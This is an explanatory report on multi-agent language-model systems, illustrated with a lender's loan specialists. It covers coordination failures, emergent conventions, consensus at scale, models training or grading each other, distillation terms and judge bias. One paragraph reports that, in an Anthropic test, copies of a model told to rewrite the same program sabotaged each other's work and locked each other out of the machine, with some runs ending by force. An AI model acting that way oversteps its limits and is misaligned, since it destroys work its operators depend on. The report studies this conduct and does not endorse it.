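The four methods look equally good if judged only by the first column of scores. The extra task, predicting whether a card was safe to play, helped more than other-play did alone. Hu and colleagues think it encouraged agents to act on what they knew about the cards, which left less room for private signals. They also had 20 members of a board-game club play with the bots. The players averaged 15.75 points with the best other-play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent.

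Other-play can't help in the game with two conventions, because they are mirror images of each other and there is no odd lever to choose instead. It also requires the developer to supply the relabellings. And if several strategies do equally well under other-play, two developers may still end up with incompatible ones, as Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) showed in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*. They proved that a rule for breaking such ties solves the formal problem. But the developers would have to share that rule, and zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid relying on such arbitrary choices.

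### Where groups of language models fail

Language models should find it easier to agree than agents that know only a card game, because they can discuss a problem before they act and have all learned from human text. But conversation also creates new difficulties. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) gave pairs of agents two copies of a maze, each with roughly half the squares hidden, and had them agree on a route. Of the 32 models tested, many that did well alone did worse with a copy of themselves, and the drop was especially large for distilled models. So even the self-play score may be well below 1.0 for language models. When the two models differed, the result depended heavily on which one started the conversation.

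The main study of failures in larger groups is by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* Six human experts read transcripts from seven frameworks, which are ready-made software for running groups of agents. From these the researchers developed MAST, a taxonomy of 14 kinds of failure in three categories. The current version covers 1,642 transcripts:

| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
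|---|---|---|
| System design | about 44% | Repeating steps, not knowing when to stop |
| Inter-agent misalignment | about 32% | Not asking for clarification, ignoring another agent's message |
| Task verification | about 24% | Stopping too early, checking badly or not at all |

"Misalignment" here means that the agents work at cross purposes, and doesn't imply harmful aims. If the lender's critic isn't sure whether "0.06" is a percentage and carries on without asking, the failure belongs in the middle category. Never checking the solver's total belongs in the last.

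These shares are rough. An earlier version, based on a little over 200 transcripts, put them at 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%, and *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes those figures. A language model labelled the larger set, and the agents ran on models such as GPT-4o that newer ones have long surpassed. A single agent can also repeat a step or stop too early, so MAST can't show how many of the failures came from using several agents, let alone from combining models with different training.

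*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applied MAST to cases where groups of agents estimated probabilities. In a group whose members criticised each other, the majority talked a minority out of a correct view. In a pipeline, later agents gave a confident estimate without checking that earlier ones had found any real evidence. A group's setup may therefore give some idea of how it will fail, though these are single cases.

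*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (October 2026) proposes a taxonomy limited to communication failures, and one conversation can show several of them. The paper covers only multi-round conversations that ended in a wrong answer. The same failures may also be common in conversations that end well, in which case a builder would learn little from finding one.

### Conventions that form without instructions

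Groups of language models can also settle on a convention that nobody gave them. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) tested populations of 24 agents. At each step, a program paired two agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents could see their own last five games, but the prompt didn't mention that they belonged to a population. With three of the four models tested, all the agents were using the same letter by population round 15, where a round is longer in a larger population. Llama 2 took more rounds. Populations of 200 also reached agreement, at a similar speed.

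In a version with only two letters, Q and M, an agent running Llama 3.1 kept its letter 99.4% of the time if it matched in its first game and switched 97.3% of the time if it didn't. A letter with a small early lead is therefore matched more often and spreads.

Chance only partly determines which letter wins. When the agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they settled on A, which individual agents already preferred. Other preferences appeared only through interaction, so testing the agents one at a time, before they had any history, wouldn't have revealed them. Llama 3.1 agents chose M in 50.8% of their first games, statistically no different from chance, but in 56.3% of their third games. They treated mirror-image histories differently. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 84.8% of the time, while one with the opposite history chose Q only 45.1% of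 the time.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used the rival letter, to see how many it took to overturn a settled convention. It took between 2% and 67% of the population, depending on the model and the letter. The 2% figure came from Llama 3, where one such agent was enough in a population of 48. A lender that adds one new specialist to a settled group therefore can't assume that the newcomer will adapt to the group.

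Each population in these experiments ran on a single model, as did each population in a follow-up study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026). The follow-up simulated much larger populations by recording how likely each model was to choose each word after each possible history. Given the words "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her", while GPT and Llama populations settled on "his", although individual agents of all four models started with nearly the same preferences. In large enough populations of a given model, any agreement was always on the same word.

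In the earlier formula, two large groups of the same model would have $p$ and $q$ both near 1 or both near 0, so their agents would usually match even if the groups had never met. For a large Qwen group and a large GPT group, one value would be near 1 and the other near 0, so their agents would almost never match at first. This is an inference, since nobody put the groups together, and the agents might well adapt after a few mismatches.

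### Agreement among 1,000 agents

A study that drew wide coverage in August 2026 tested groups of up to 1,000 agents. In the preprint version, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) had agents choose between two meaningless options, starting from an even split. One agent at a time saw a list of everyone else's current choices and chose again. The agents had no reward or memory, and the prompt didn't ask them to agree. In groups of 50, with each agent choosing about ten times, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo reached it in none.

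For nine of the ten models, the probability of choosing an option closely followed

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\bigr],$$

where $m$ is that option's share of the group minus the other's, and $\beta$ measures how strongly the model follows the majority. Suppose the group is split 60 to 40, so $m = 0.2$ for the leading option. With $\beta = 1$, an agent picks that option about 60% of the time, which merely reproduces the split. With $\beta = 3.75$, the value De Marzo and colleagues used to model GPT-4 Turbo, it does so about 82% of the time, and the lead grows. For a group of $N$ agents to reach full agreement in a reasonable time, $\beta$ has to exceed roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln N$, or 1.7 for 30 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

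For most models, $\beta$ eventually fell as the group grew, and beyond a certain size agreement became very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues put that size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size they tried. The evidence at that size is thin, because they timed only one GPT-4 Turbo run with 1,000 agents. They report no groups that mixed models.

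It isn't clear what causes the limit. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) repeated the measurement and found that agents always followed a majority of 75 to 25, however long the list, but got worse at detecting a slight majority as the list grew. If that difficulty causes the limit, a builder might raise it by giving the agents a count. But De Marzo and colleagues found no major difference between models or list lengths on plain counting tasks, and they attribute the effect to the social wording of the prompt. Repeating the test with the totals printed above the list would help settle the question.

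The agents were also agreeing on an arbitrary option, and De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that the results don't show agents can already work together on complex tasks. If the lender's agents followed the majority as readily on loan calculations, they could all agree on the wrong total.

### Copies of one model at work

Agents running the same model can agree on conventions more easily than agents running different models, because they start with the same habits. But they still have trouble with other parts of teamwork. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) shows this in tests where each group consisted of copies of one Claude model.

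Forty-five agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They had identical instructions and a shared forum, and reviewed each other's findings. They built their own tools and came to specialise in different kinds of flaw without anyone assigning roles. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. These totals overstate the group's advantage, because the separate agents were told to search only the core code, and about half of the group's flaws were outside it. Within the core code, both approaches used a similar number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so running both would have found more than running either alone.

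In that search, one agent's mistake didn't spoil another's work. Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a computer game, where the parts had to fit together. Agents on two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, edited the same files, and much of their work conflicted and never got into the game. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their work accepted, but mainly by keeping to their own files. Only agents on Sonnet 5 shared files and still got their work accepted, though the games were bad with every model.

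The habits that help copies agree can cause problems when the copies need to do different things. In one early game test, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate lines of work exactly the same name. In another experiment, Anthropic asked each agent in a group to make something impressive, and over half chose one of two kinds of program. Although the agents could have told each other about the problems they ran into, those with similar projects failed in similar ways.

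Anthropic also tested whether agents could tell which sources to trust. An agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so a careful agent could identify the liar by comparing them for contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while that of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

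Another test required agents to trust information that only one of them had. Groups of four chose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, and the facts that only one member knew favoured the better one. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time. The other models' groups did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Telling agents to be more sceptical could help with the lying scout but make this problem worse, since they might also dismiss the one colleague who knows the decisive fact.

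### What a builder can do

The easiest protection is a fixed message format. If the lender requires a field called "annual rate in per cent", a program can reject a message that lacks it, and neither model has to infer what the rate means. But models can also make mistakes in the format itself. *MASLab* (2025) ran a framework called AgentVerse on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that format errors caused 53% of its failures on a broad knowledge test and 57% on mathematics problems. The lender should test each specialist on the format after fine-tuning, because forgetting can affect this skill too. Cemri and colleagues also argue that message standards aren't enough. A message can follow the format and give the correct interest rate, yet omit a fee because the solver failed to infer that the critic needed it.

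The evidence for explicit roles is mixed. Cemri and colleagues improved results by clarifying roles and strengthening verification, but in Anthropic's game experiment it made little difference whether the prompt prescribed roles or appointed one agent as chief executive. Roles matter more if the agents' instructions could conflict. When Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language and without being told about the others, they sabotaged each other's work and locked each other out of the machine. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, but most runs with the two older models ended by force or never settled. The lender's instructions should therefore specify who owns each part of the work and which person to ask when two instructions conflict.

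A coordinator can translate between specialists that use different conventions. If six models all talk to each other, there are 15 pairs that could misunderstand one another, but only six if each model talks only to a coordinator. Using a coordinator requires extra messages, and it may split up work that one agent could have done faster, as happened in the Minecraft tests. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes an alternative without a central controller. Agents bid virtual money for the chance to act, gain or lose money according to what they contribute, and gradually specialise. In several tasks, groups of limited agents did better than a more powerful system working alone.

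The specialists can also practise together before any customer sees their work, either by handling sample loans and keeping notes or by training jointly with a shared reward. But practice with one partner can create the same private conventions as self-play, and a group that runs for long enough may develop its own vocabulary. Varying the partners may not be enough to prevent this. Hu and colleagues found that training with a population of agents didn't produce good cross-play in Hanabi, and that shuffling arbitrary details worked better. The lender could similarly change the order of the fields or the names of the agents between practice loans, so that the models can't attach a meaning to them.

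Whatever the lender chooses, it should test the specialists with models they weren't trained with. Suppose it trains three solver–critic pairs separately. Matching every solver with every critic gives nine pairs, three that trained together and six that didn't. If the pairs that trained together get 90% of loans right and the new pairs get 60%, the models have probably learned conventions that only their training partners share, and replacing either model in a pair could break the system. The lender should run each pair twice, once with each model going first, and repeat the test whenever a supplier updates a model.

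## Having models write training data for each other

Models can improve by training on text that other models in their group wrote, at least in subjects such as mathematics where someone can check the answers. This would let the lender's solver, critic and writer keep some of what they learn from working together. They could all train on the group's joint work, which is a form of mutual training, or one of them could learn from a teacher whose weights stay fixed, which is distillation. Companies already use distillation to build very large models, while researchers have tried mutual training mostly on small ones.

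### How multiagent finetuning works

In *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) train copies of one model on the copies' own debates. The developer makes six copies, three generators and three critics. Each generator answers a question separately. Each critic then takes one generator's answer, reads a summary of the other two and writes a new answer. The most common new answer becomes the group's answer, $\hat{y}$, which the method treats as correct without checking an answer key.

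The six models then get separate training sets. A generator's set contains the questions on which its own first answer matched $\hat{y}$, with the solutions it wrote. A critic's set contains whole exchanges that ended in $\hat{y}$, in a mixture of two kinds:

$$\mathcal{D}^{C} = w\,\mathcal{D}^{C-} + (1-w)\,\mathcal{D}^{C+}$$

$\mathcal{D}^{C-}$ contains examples where the first answer differed from $\hat{y}$ and the critic changed it, while $\mathcal{D}^{C+}$ contains examples where the first answer matched $\hat{y}$ and the critic kept it. The developer chooses $w$, the share of training examples with changed answers. A critic trained only on changed answers might learn to change every answer, and one trained only on kept answers might learn to copy the first answer.

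After fine-tuning each model on its own set, the developer has the new generators and critics debate the questions again. Their answers supply the data for the next round.

Suppose one of the training questions is about a customer who borrows £1,440 without interest, pays a £360 fee and repays £120 a month. How many payments will she make? Two generators answer 12 and the third answers 15. After the debate all three critics answer 12, so $\hat{y} = 12$, and the models get these records:

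| Model | What goes into its training set |
|---|---|
| Generators 1 and 2 | The question and their own solutions, ending in 12 |
| Generator 3 | Nothing, because it answered 15 |
| Critics 1 and 2 | An exchange that starts at 12 and stays there |
| Critic 3 | An exchange that starts at 15 and changes to 12 |

If the customer paid the fee at the start, 12 is right and these are good examples. But if the lender added the fee to the loan, the customer owes £1,800 and will make 15 payments. The table would be the same in both cases, but in the second, generators 1 and 2 would learn to ignore the fee, critic 3 would learn to replace a right answer with a wrong one, and the only correct solution would be missing from the data.

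This probably happened often in the experiments. Before any training, debating copies of Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, solved 53.4% of the test problems in MATH, a set of competition problems. The training problems came from the same collection, so close to half of the group's answers to them were probably wrong too. Debating copies of Mistral 7B scored 18.2% on the test, so most of their answers to the training problems must have been wrong. Both models still improved. One likely reason is that copies agree less often when they are wrong, so a wrong group answer adds fewer records to the training sets. That wouldn't help a lender whose solvers all forget the fee, because they would tend to agree on the wrong answer.

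### Results and cost

Subramaniam and colleagues used three agents, 500 training problems and 500 different test problems. They ran two rounds of debate, counting the generators' first answers as a round. The table gives the percentage of MATH problems solved after a single round of training. For the "one tuned model" column, they fine-tuned one model on the debate data and then had copies of it debate.

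| Model | Alone | Debate, no training | Debate, one tuned model | Multiagent finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 45.6 | 53.4 | 56.8 | 58.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.8 | 55.7 | 56.8 | 60.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 46.8 | 51.6 | 52.4 | 57.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 16.6 | 18.2 | 19.2 | 22.5 |

With Phi-3, training six models instead of one raised the score by only 2.0 points, and each score has a standard error of about 2.2, so the gain could easily be chance. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the whole pattern, because multiagent finetuning also scored higher with the other three models, and with all four on two easier sets of problems. But the standard errors are about what one would calculate from 500 right or wrong answers, so they don't seem to include variation between training runs.

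The later rounds are better evidence. After five rounds, Phi-3 reached 66.0% and Mistral 28.2%, whereas the single tuned model stopped improving after its first round and then got worse.

Subramaniam and colleagues think the difference comes from diversity. When one model trains on the group's answers, its copies solve problems in much the same way, and a debate between them adds little. Six models that each train on their own solutions can become more different from each other. Over the rounds, the group's answers stayed as varied as before or became more so, while the single model's became more alike. This held by several measures, such as how low a probability one critic assigned to the other critics' text.

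The paper also offers a simple mathematical model of why this happens. Three AI models start out equally good at three topics, and each trains on the questions it gets right. A small lucky lead in one topic then grows, and skill in the other two falls because the mathematical model assumes a fixed total of skill. But nothing in the mathematical model makes the three AI models pick different topics. If each one's early lead is in a random topic, all three will specialise in different topics only two times in nine.

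Giving the agents different labels in their prompts didn't have the same effect. Llama 3 agents labelled as particular generators or critics scored 50.8%, about the same as in ordinary debate. Without trained critics, GPT-3.5's score fell from 60.6% to 50.8%, but Phi-3's fell only from 58.8% to 56.6%.

The developer has to train and store six models. Each question then takes about nine model calls: three first answers, three summaries and three revisions. Subramaniam and colleagues needed 120 to 240 GB of graphics memory. They reported a running time of 12 to 24 hours in one place and 30 to 36 hours in another. A lender that wants a model that is cheap to run would get much less from the method, because a good part of the gain comes from debating each new question. When Phi-3 trained on the debate data and then answered alone, it scored 50.2%.

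### Attempts with newer models

GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 are several generations old. The closest work from 2026 varies the method, and most of it still uses models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

In *MADA-RL*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) kept the three generators and three critics but made each one a LoRA adapter on a single 1.5-billion-parameter model, which greatly reduces storage. They trained the adapters using rewards based on known answers. Average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems rose from 39.9% to 41.9%. DeepScaleR, a single model trained from the same starting point on far more data, scored 44.3%.

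*The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving Model Collaboration Systems* (Feng, Panaganti and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the lender's situation. It started with three specialists fine-tuned separately from the same base, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on different kinds of data. The specialists produced joint answers through debate, routing, merging, or averaging their token probabilities. Each one then trained on those answers, and the cycle ran three times. Across 15 tasks and several set-ups, including groups of general models, individual models improved by an average of 8.0% and the groups by 14.9%.

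With routing and debate, the gains averaged 19.6% for the specialists and 10.0% for a group of general models. Specialisation may not be the only reason for the larger gain, because the general models also had different bases. When specialists averaged their token probabilities, their score on one knowledge test fell from 73.7% to 27.1%.

If all the specialists train on the same joint answers, they may lose the differences that made the group useful. Feng, Panaganti and colleagues therefore trained each model on equal shares of the joint answers, the best member's answers and its own. This did 4.7% better on average than using the joint answers alone. On three tasks, their loop outperformed multiagent finetuning and two other methods by 7.7% on average. The loop also helped when the group used multiagent finetuning to produce its joint answers, raising the group's score on questions about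 tables from 76.0% to 79.2%.

Models can also write comments for each other to learn from. Byeon, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Be My Tutor*, paired versions of Qwen3-8B with different strengths in science. One model answers a question and the other criticises the answer without revealing the solution. The first model then rereads its answer alongside the criticism and, if it has one, a correct solution of its own. Training makes the model's unaided predictions more like the ones it makes with this help. The two models then swap roles.

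A materials specialist and a physics specialist both improved in both subjects. The materials model went from 65.1% to 70.5% in materials and from 48.1% to 55.3% in physics. When it trained alone by a similar method, without a tutor, its materials score fell to 62.2%. Training alone by reward worked better than that, and in one comparison the pair beat it by only 0.1 points.

Bad tutors did real damage. Those that Byeon and colleagues classed as unreliable turned correct answers into wrong ones 2.4 times as often as reliable tutors did. To decide which models may teach, they add up how far each one falls behind the better of the two in each subject:

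$$\Delta^i = \sum_{d}\frac{s_d^* - s_d^i}{s_d^*}$$

Here $s_d^i$ is model $i$'s score in subject $d$, and $s_d^*$ is the higher of the two models' scores. A model with $\Delta$ above 0.2 may not teach in that round. If one model scores 100 and 70 in two subjects and the other scores 70 and 100, both have $\Delta = 0.3$ and neither may teach, although each is far ahead in one subject. Each model could instead teach its best subject, but even in their best subjects, unreliable tutors turned correct answers into wrong ones 1.4 times as often as reliable tutors did.

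The rule may have made much of the teaching one-way, at least at first. Judging by the models' initial test scores, only one model would have taught the other at the start in two of the three pairs. A lender with very different specialist models could find that few of them qualify to teach the others.

In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three small models, built on different base models, learn from each other without an answer key. The models answered in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and the last answer served as the group's. Accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 points on three sets of mathematics problems, and the gains levelled off with repeated training.

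It isn't clear why this works. Every model except the last trains on its own answer, and the method gives more weight to answers that did less to predict the group's answer. Training on an answer makes it more likely, so the published formula seems to most strongly reinforce the answers that did least to predict the group's. Much of the benefit may come from the last model, which trains on the group's answer. The models change order between passes through the data, so each can have a turn at being last.

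In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6, the most capable model in this line of work, on transcripts of its own copies. The copies divided up research tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy. The same model judged the results, revised the division of labour and picked the best transcripts for training. After two cycles, outside models preferred the trained model's work to the original's 69.9% of the time.

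Lee and colleagues also compared training on transcripts from teams with training on transcripts from a single agent. The model trained on team transcripts beat the original model 68.3% of the time, while the one trained on single-agent transcripts beat it 64.0% of the time, even though the single-agent set was about 1.4 times as large. These percentages come from only three test tasks, so the gap is weak evidence that teams write better training data. Every copy shares one set of weights, so the experiment can't show whether specialists would stay different from each other.

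### Distillation from a fixed teacher

In the simplest form of distillation, a fixed teacher, usually a stronger model, writes answers and the student trains on them, as in the travel-planning study *IMAGINE*. This takes little compute and requires only the teacher's text. But the teacher's answers may not show the student how to continue after making its own mistake halfway through a calculation.

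On-policy distillation deals with this by letting the student write the answers. The teacher reads each one and, at every token, supplies the probabilities it would have given to the possible next tokens. The student then adjusts its own probabilities to reduce

$$\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\big\|\,p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr),$$

where $x$ is the question, $y_{<t}$ is what the student has written so far, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.

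Suppose the student has written "interest is charged on the" and assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of "original" and "remaining" as the next word. The teacher assigns them 0.1 and 0.9. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a version in which the feedback on a token is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. If the student writes "original", the feedback is ln(0.1/0.5), or −1.61, which makes that word less likely. If it writes "remaining", the feedback is +0.59.

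Several developers now use this method to combine separately tuned specialists into one model. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained a separate expert for each of several areas, such as mathematics and coding, first on examples and then by reinforcement learning. It then trained one general model with the experts as teachers. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same procedure with twelve specialists of 250 billion parameters each. Each question goes to only one teacher, so the amount of computation doesn't grow with the number of teachers, and the developers keep the idle ones in ordinary memory. MiMo-V2-Flash, which also learned from several teachers, matched or beat its strongest teacher in most areas.

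A lender that owns its specialists could do the same and run one model instead of three, but some skills transfer better than others. In *No Pain, More Gain* (2026), a student that started from the specialists' common base nearly matched its finance teacher but fell well short of its medical and tool-use teachers, which had both learned by supervised fine-tuning. The student did considerably better when it started from a merger of the specialists.

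The more elaborate method may also be unnecessary. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which carefully tuned training on fixed teacher data did as well as on-policy distillation from several teachers. In the same study, merging the weights recovered most of the gains, so the lender should try merging first.

On-policy distillation also requires the teacher's token probabilities and, in its usual form, a student that splits text into the same tokens as the teacher. A lender can meet both conditions when its specialists are fine-tuned from the same base model. If the teacher is a commercial model, the lender will usually have only the text that the model generates.

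### What makes the data useful

Training data helps only if it demonstrates something the student can't already do reliably. A stronger teacher or a specialist in another field can provide that. In multiagent finetuning, no copy starts out more capable than the others, but the group can make more attempts at each question and compare them. How much the first round could teach depended on how far the untrained group outscored a single copy. The lender can measure the same gap on a few hundred marked loans. If its specialists do no better together than the best of them does alone, their joint answers probably aren't worth training on.

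Developers also need a way to recognise good answers. When no program can check them, developers rely on votes or another model's judgement. In *SAGE* (2026), one role writes new problems for the others, and the system keeps a problem only if a critic scores its quality highly enough and it passes an external check. In the set-up with checkable answers, the external check alone determines whether a solution is right.

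Filtering works best where the teacher already does well. Suppose the lender's solver writes 1,000 solutions for ordinary loans, of which 800 are right, and 1,000 for loans with a payment holiday, of which 200 are right. A checker accepts every correct solution and one in ten wrong ones. The lender keeps 820 ordinary solutions, 2% of them wrong, and 280 payment-holiday solutions, 29% of them wrong. Payment-holiday loans made up half of the questions but make up a quarter of the filtered data. The lender could restore the balance by generating more attempts at these loans, but it would also need a stricter check to lower their error rate.

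A correct final answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning either. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) examines specialists trained on questions and answers with no worked solutions. Many lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer, and the developer's training method affects which one the specialist learns and passes on to the student. If the lender trains its solver only on final figures, a person should read some of the solver's workings before the lender uses them to teach the writer, though reading them won't reveal hidden traits.

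Discarded answers can be useful too. *AgentArk* (2026) trains a single model on debates and prioritizes those in which an agent corrected an initial mistake after criticism. *Parameters vs. Context* (2026) has a weak model debate a stronger critic and compares the results with known answers. The weak model then learns to produce the reliable answers and give lower probability to the misleading ones. In the loan example, if the known answer were 15, critic 3's exchange would be used to train the model not to drop the fee.

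Finally, the data has to stay varied, because models that all train on the same filtered answers will tend to share mistakes. Separate training sets help, as does including some of each model's own answers, though repeated rounds can still gradually remove rare content.

### Permission to use a model's output

One reason Subramaniam and colleagues give for having models learn from their own group is that commercial providers often prohibit training on their models' output. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use output to develop competing models, and Anthropic's commercial terms contain a similar ban. A model that writes loan letters might not compete with either company, but the lender should confirm this with the provider before generating any data. Other developers are more permissive. DeepSeek, for example, released R1 under a licence that expressly allows distillation.

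The conditions depend on which model wrote the text, so a lender that mixes text from several teacher models has to meet every developer's terms. It should record the source of each training example. Otherwise it may have to discard a whole data set, and any model trained on it, because of one developer's terms.

These terms have led to disputes. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to collect millions of exchanges with Claude and train their own models on them. Anthropic objected to the unauthorised use but called distillation itself a legitimate method, which developers routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models.

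## Having models grade or run each other's training

A model can change another model's weights without writing any of the other model's training text. The lender's critic could score the solver's answers, with the scores used as the reward for reinforcement learning, or it could run the solver's fine-tuning in place of the engineer. Both methods save human work, but they also let the critic's biases affect the solver's weights.

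### Training a group together

In joint reinforcement learning, several models work on the same question, and each one's reward depends partly on the others' answers. *Coevolving with the Other You* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early version called CORY, which starts with two copies of one model. One copy, the pioneer, answers the question, and the other, the observer, answers it after reading the pioneer's attempt. Both copies train, and they swap roles from time to time, so each also practises answering without help.

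Ma and colleagues compared CORY with PPO, a standard algorithm for training a single model by reinforcement learning. They used GPT-2 and Llama 2, both now very old. CORY got better results, trained more reliably and was less prone to distribution collapse, in which a model's output degenerates as it is trained to increase the reward.

Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL2*, applied joint training to debates. In the first turn, each agent answers alone. In later turns, each reads everyone's earlier answers, including its own, and answers again. The most common answer in the last turn is the group's. A separate model, the verifier, has learned from problems with known answers to estimate how likely a solution is to be right, and its estimates become the agents' rewards. For the answer that agent $a$ gives in turn $t$, the reward is

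$$R_{t,a} = \frac{V_{t,a} + \sum_{t'=t+1}^{T}\gamma^{t'-t}\,\bar V_{t'}}{\sum_{t'=t}^{T}\gamma^{t'-t}},$$

where $V_{t,a}$ is the verifier's score for that answer, $\bar V_{t'}$ is the group's average score in a later turn, $T$ is the last turn, and $\gamma$ can give later turns less weight. Suppose the solver's first answer scores 0.2 and the critic's scores 0.8. They read each other's answers, and both score 0.9 in the second and last turn. With $\gamma = 1$, the solver's reward for its first answer is (0.2 + 0.9)/2 = 0.55, and the critic's is 0.85.

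Park and colleagues tested groups of three Phi-3 models on school mathematics problems. Without joint training, the group got 67.7% right after the first turn but only 64.0% after the third, because in the last turn the models changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. A jointly trained group reached about 81%. When judging whether one statement follows from another, the jointly trained group scored about 53%, compared with 47% for the group without joint training. Joint training also helped when Phi-3 worked with a Qwen or Llama model.

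The models had learned to use other models' answers. When they saw only the question, they did no better than before training. Some of this skill carried over to a new subject. A group trained on the logic test scored 72.0% on the mathematics problems, 8 points higher than the untrained group.

It's less clear how much of the gain required training the models together. The main experiments compare trained groups with untrained ones, and don't include a single model trained by reinforcement learning alongside partners that weren't being trained. Park and colleagues use a simple game to argue that such a model would learn to work alone unless its partners cooperated often enough. They also tried supervised fine-tuning on the best 1,280 of 12,800 debate transcripts, which lowered accuracy by about 11 points. Multiagent finetuning did gain from supervised training on debates, so the failure may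 come from how Park and colleagues built their training set.

MADA-RL, the closest method from 2026, brought a more modest average gain of 2.0 points.

### Working out who earned the reward

A shared reward doesn't show which model earned it, a difficulty researchers call the credit assignment problem. In the example with the solver and the critic, both get full credit for the 0.9 in the second turn, although the critic's first answer may have produced all of the improvement. The solver's first answer would have received the same credit even if no model had used it.

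Over many attempts, this partly corrects itself, because useless answers don't tend to precede unusually good results. But the correction takes more attempts in a larger group. If six members each add the same amount of random variation to the score, each accounts for only a sixth of the variation, and training has to separate that member's effect from the rest.

The lender can measure the critic's contribution by running the same loans with and without its messages. If the solver gets 80% right with the critic and 70% without it, the critic adds 10 points, though the lender would need about 150 attempts of each kind to clearly distinguish a gap of that size from chance. Doing this for every member throughout training would require many extra runs.

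Park and colleagues tried adding bonuses for particular kinds of contribution. An agent could earn one by changing a wrong answer to a right one, or by giving an answer just before the majority changed from wrong to right. It could earn the second kind even if its own answer was wrong, because a wrong answer may contain a useful step. The bonuses helped only a little. They also don't remove the problem, since an agent can collect a bonus when another agent caused the majority to change.

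### Using a model as the judge

When no program can check a model's work, as with the writer's letters, developers often use another language model to grade it, a method called LLM-as-a-judge. The judge scores an answer or picks the better of two, and training uses that score or choice as the reward. Random errors in judging mostly slow training, but consistent errors are worse because the model being trained learns to produce whatever the judge overrates.

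One such error is favouring related models. Suppose a judge picks its relative outright in 10% of comparisons and judges the other 90% fairly. A student that is exactly as good as its rival will appear to win

$$0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.50 = 55\%$$

of the time. A student that deserves to win only 45% will appear to win 50.5%, so the lender would choose the worse model.

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this bias in judges related to the model that wrote the student's training data. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers, then had the same three models compare the students in pairs. Their score measures how much more often a student wins when its own teacher is the judge than it does on average across the two teachers. If the students are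 evenly matched and the judges equally biased, a score of 20% means that each judge picks its own student 60% of the time, as it would if it automatically chose that student in 20% of comparisons and split the rest evenly.

The scores were between 16% and 28% for pairs of judges that included Gemini, but close to zero for the pair GPT-4o and Llama. Those two could still have been unfair, because the score doesn't measure a bias that both judges share toward the same student.

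For GPT-4o and Gemini, Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data:

| The training data came from | Average bias score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Another model in the same series as the judge | 8.9% |
| A model from a different series in the same family | 2.8% |

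So the bias can pass through an intermediate model with almost no reduction. It also grew with the share of the student's data that came from the related model, with no safe threshold. It was much smaller, at 5.2%, when students learned from the related model's choices between pairs of answers instead of from its text. A model that only grades may therefore pass less bias to a student than one that writes the student's training examples.

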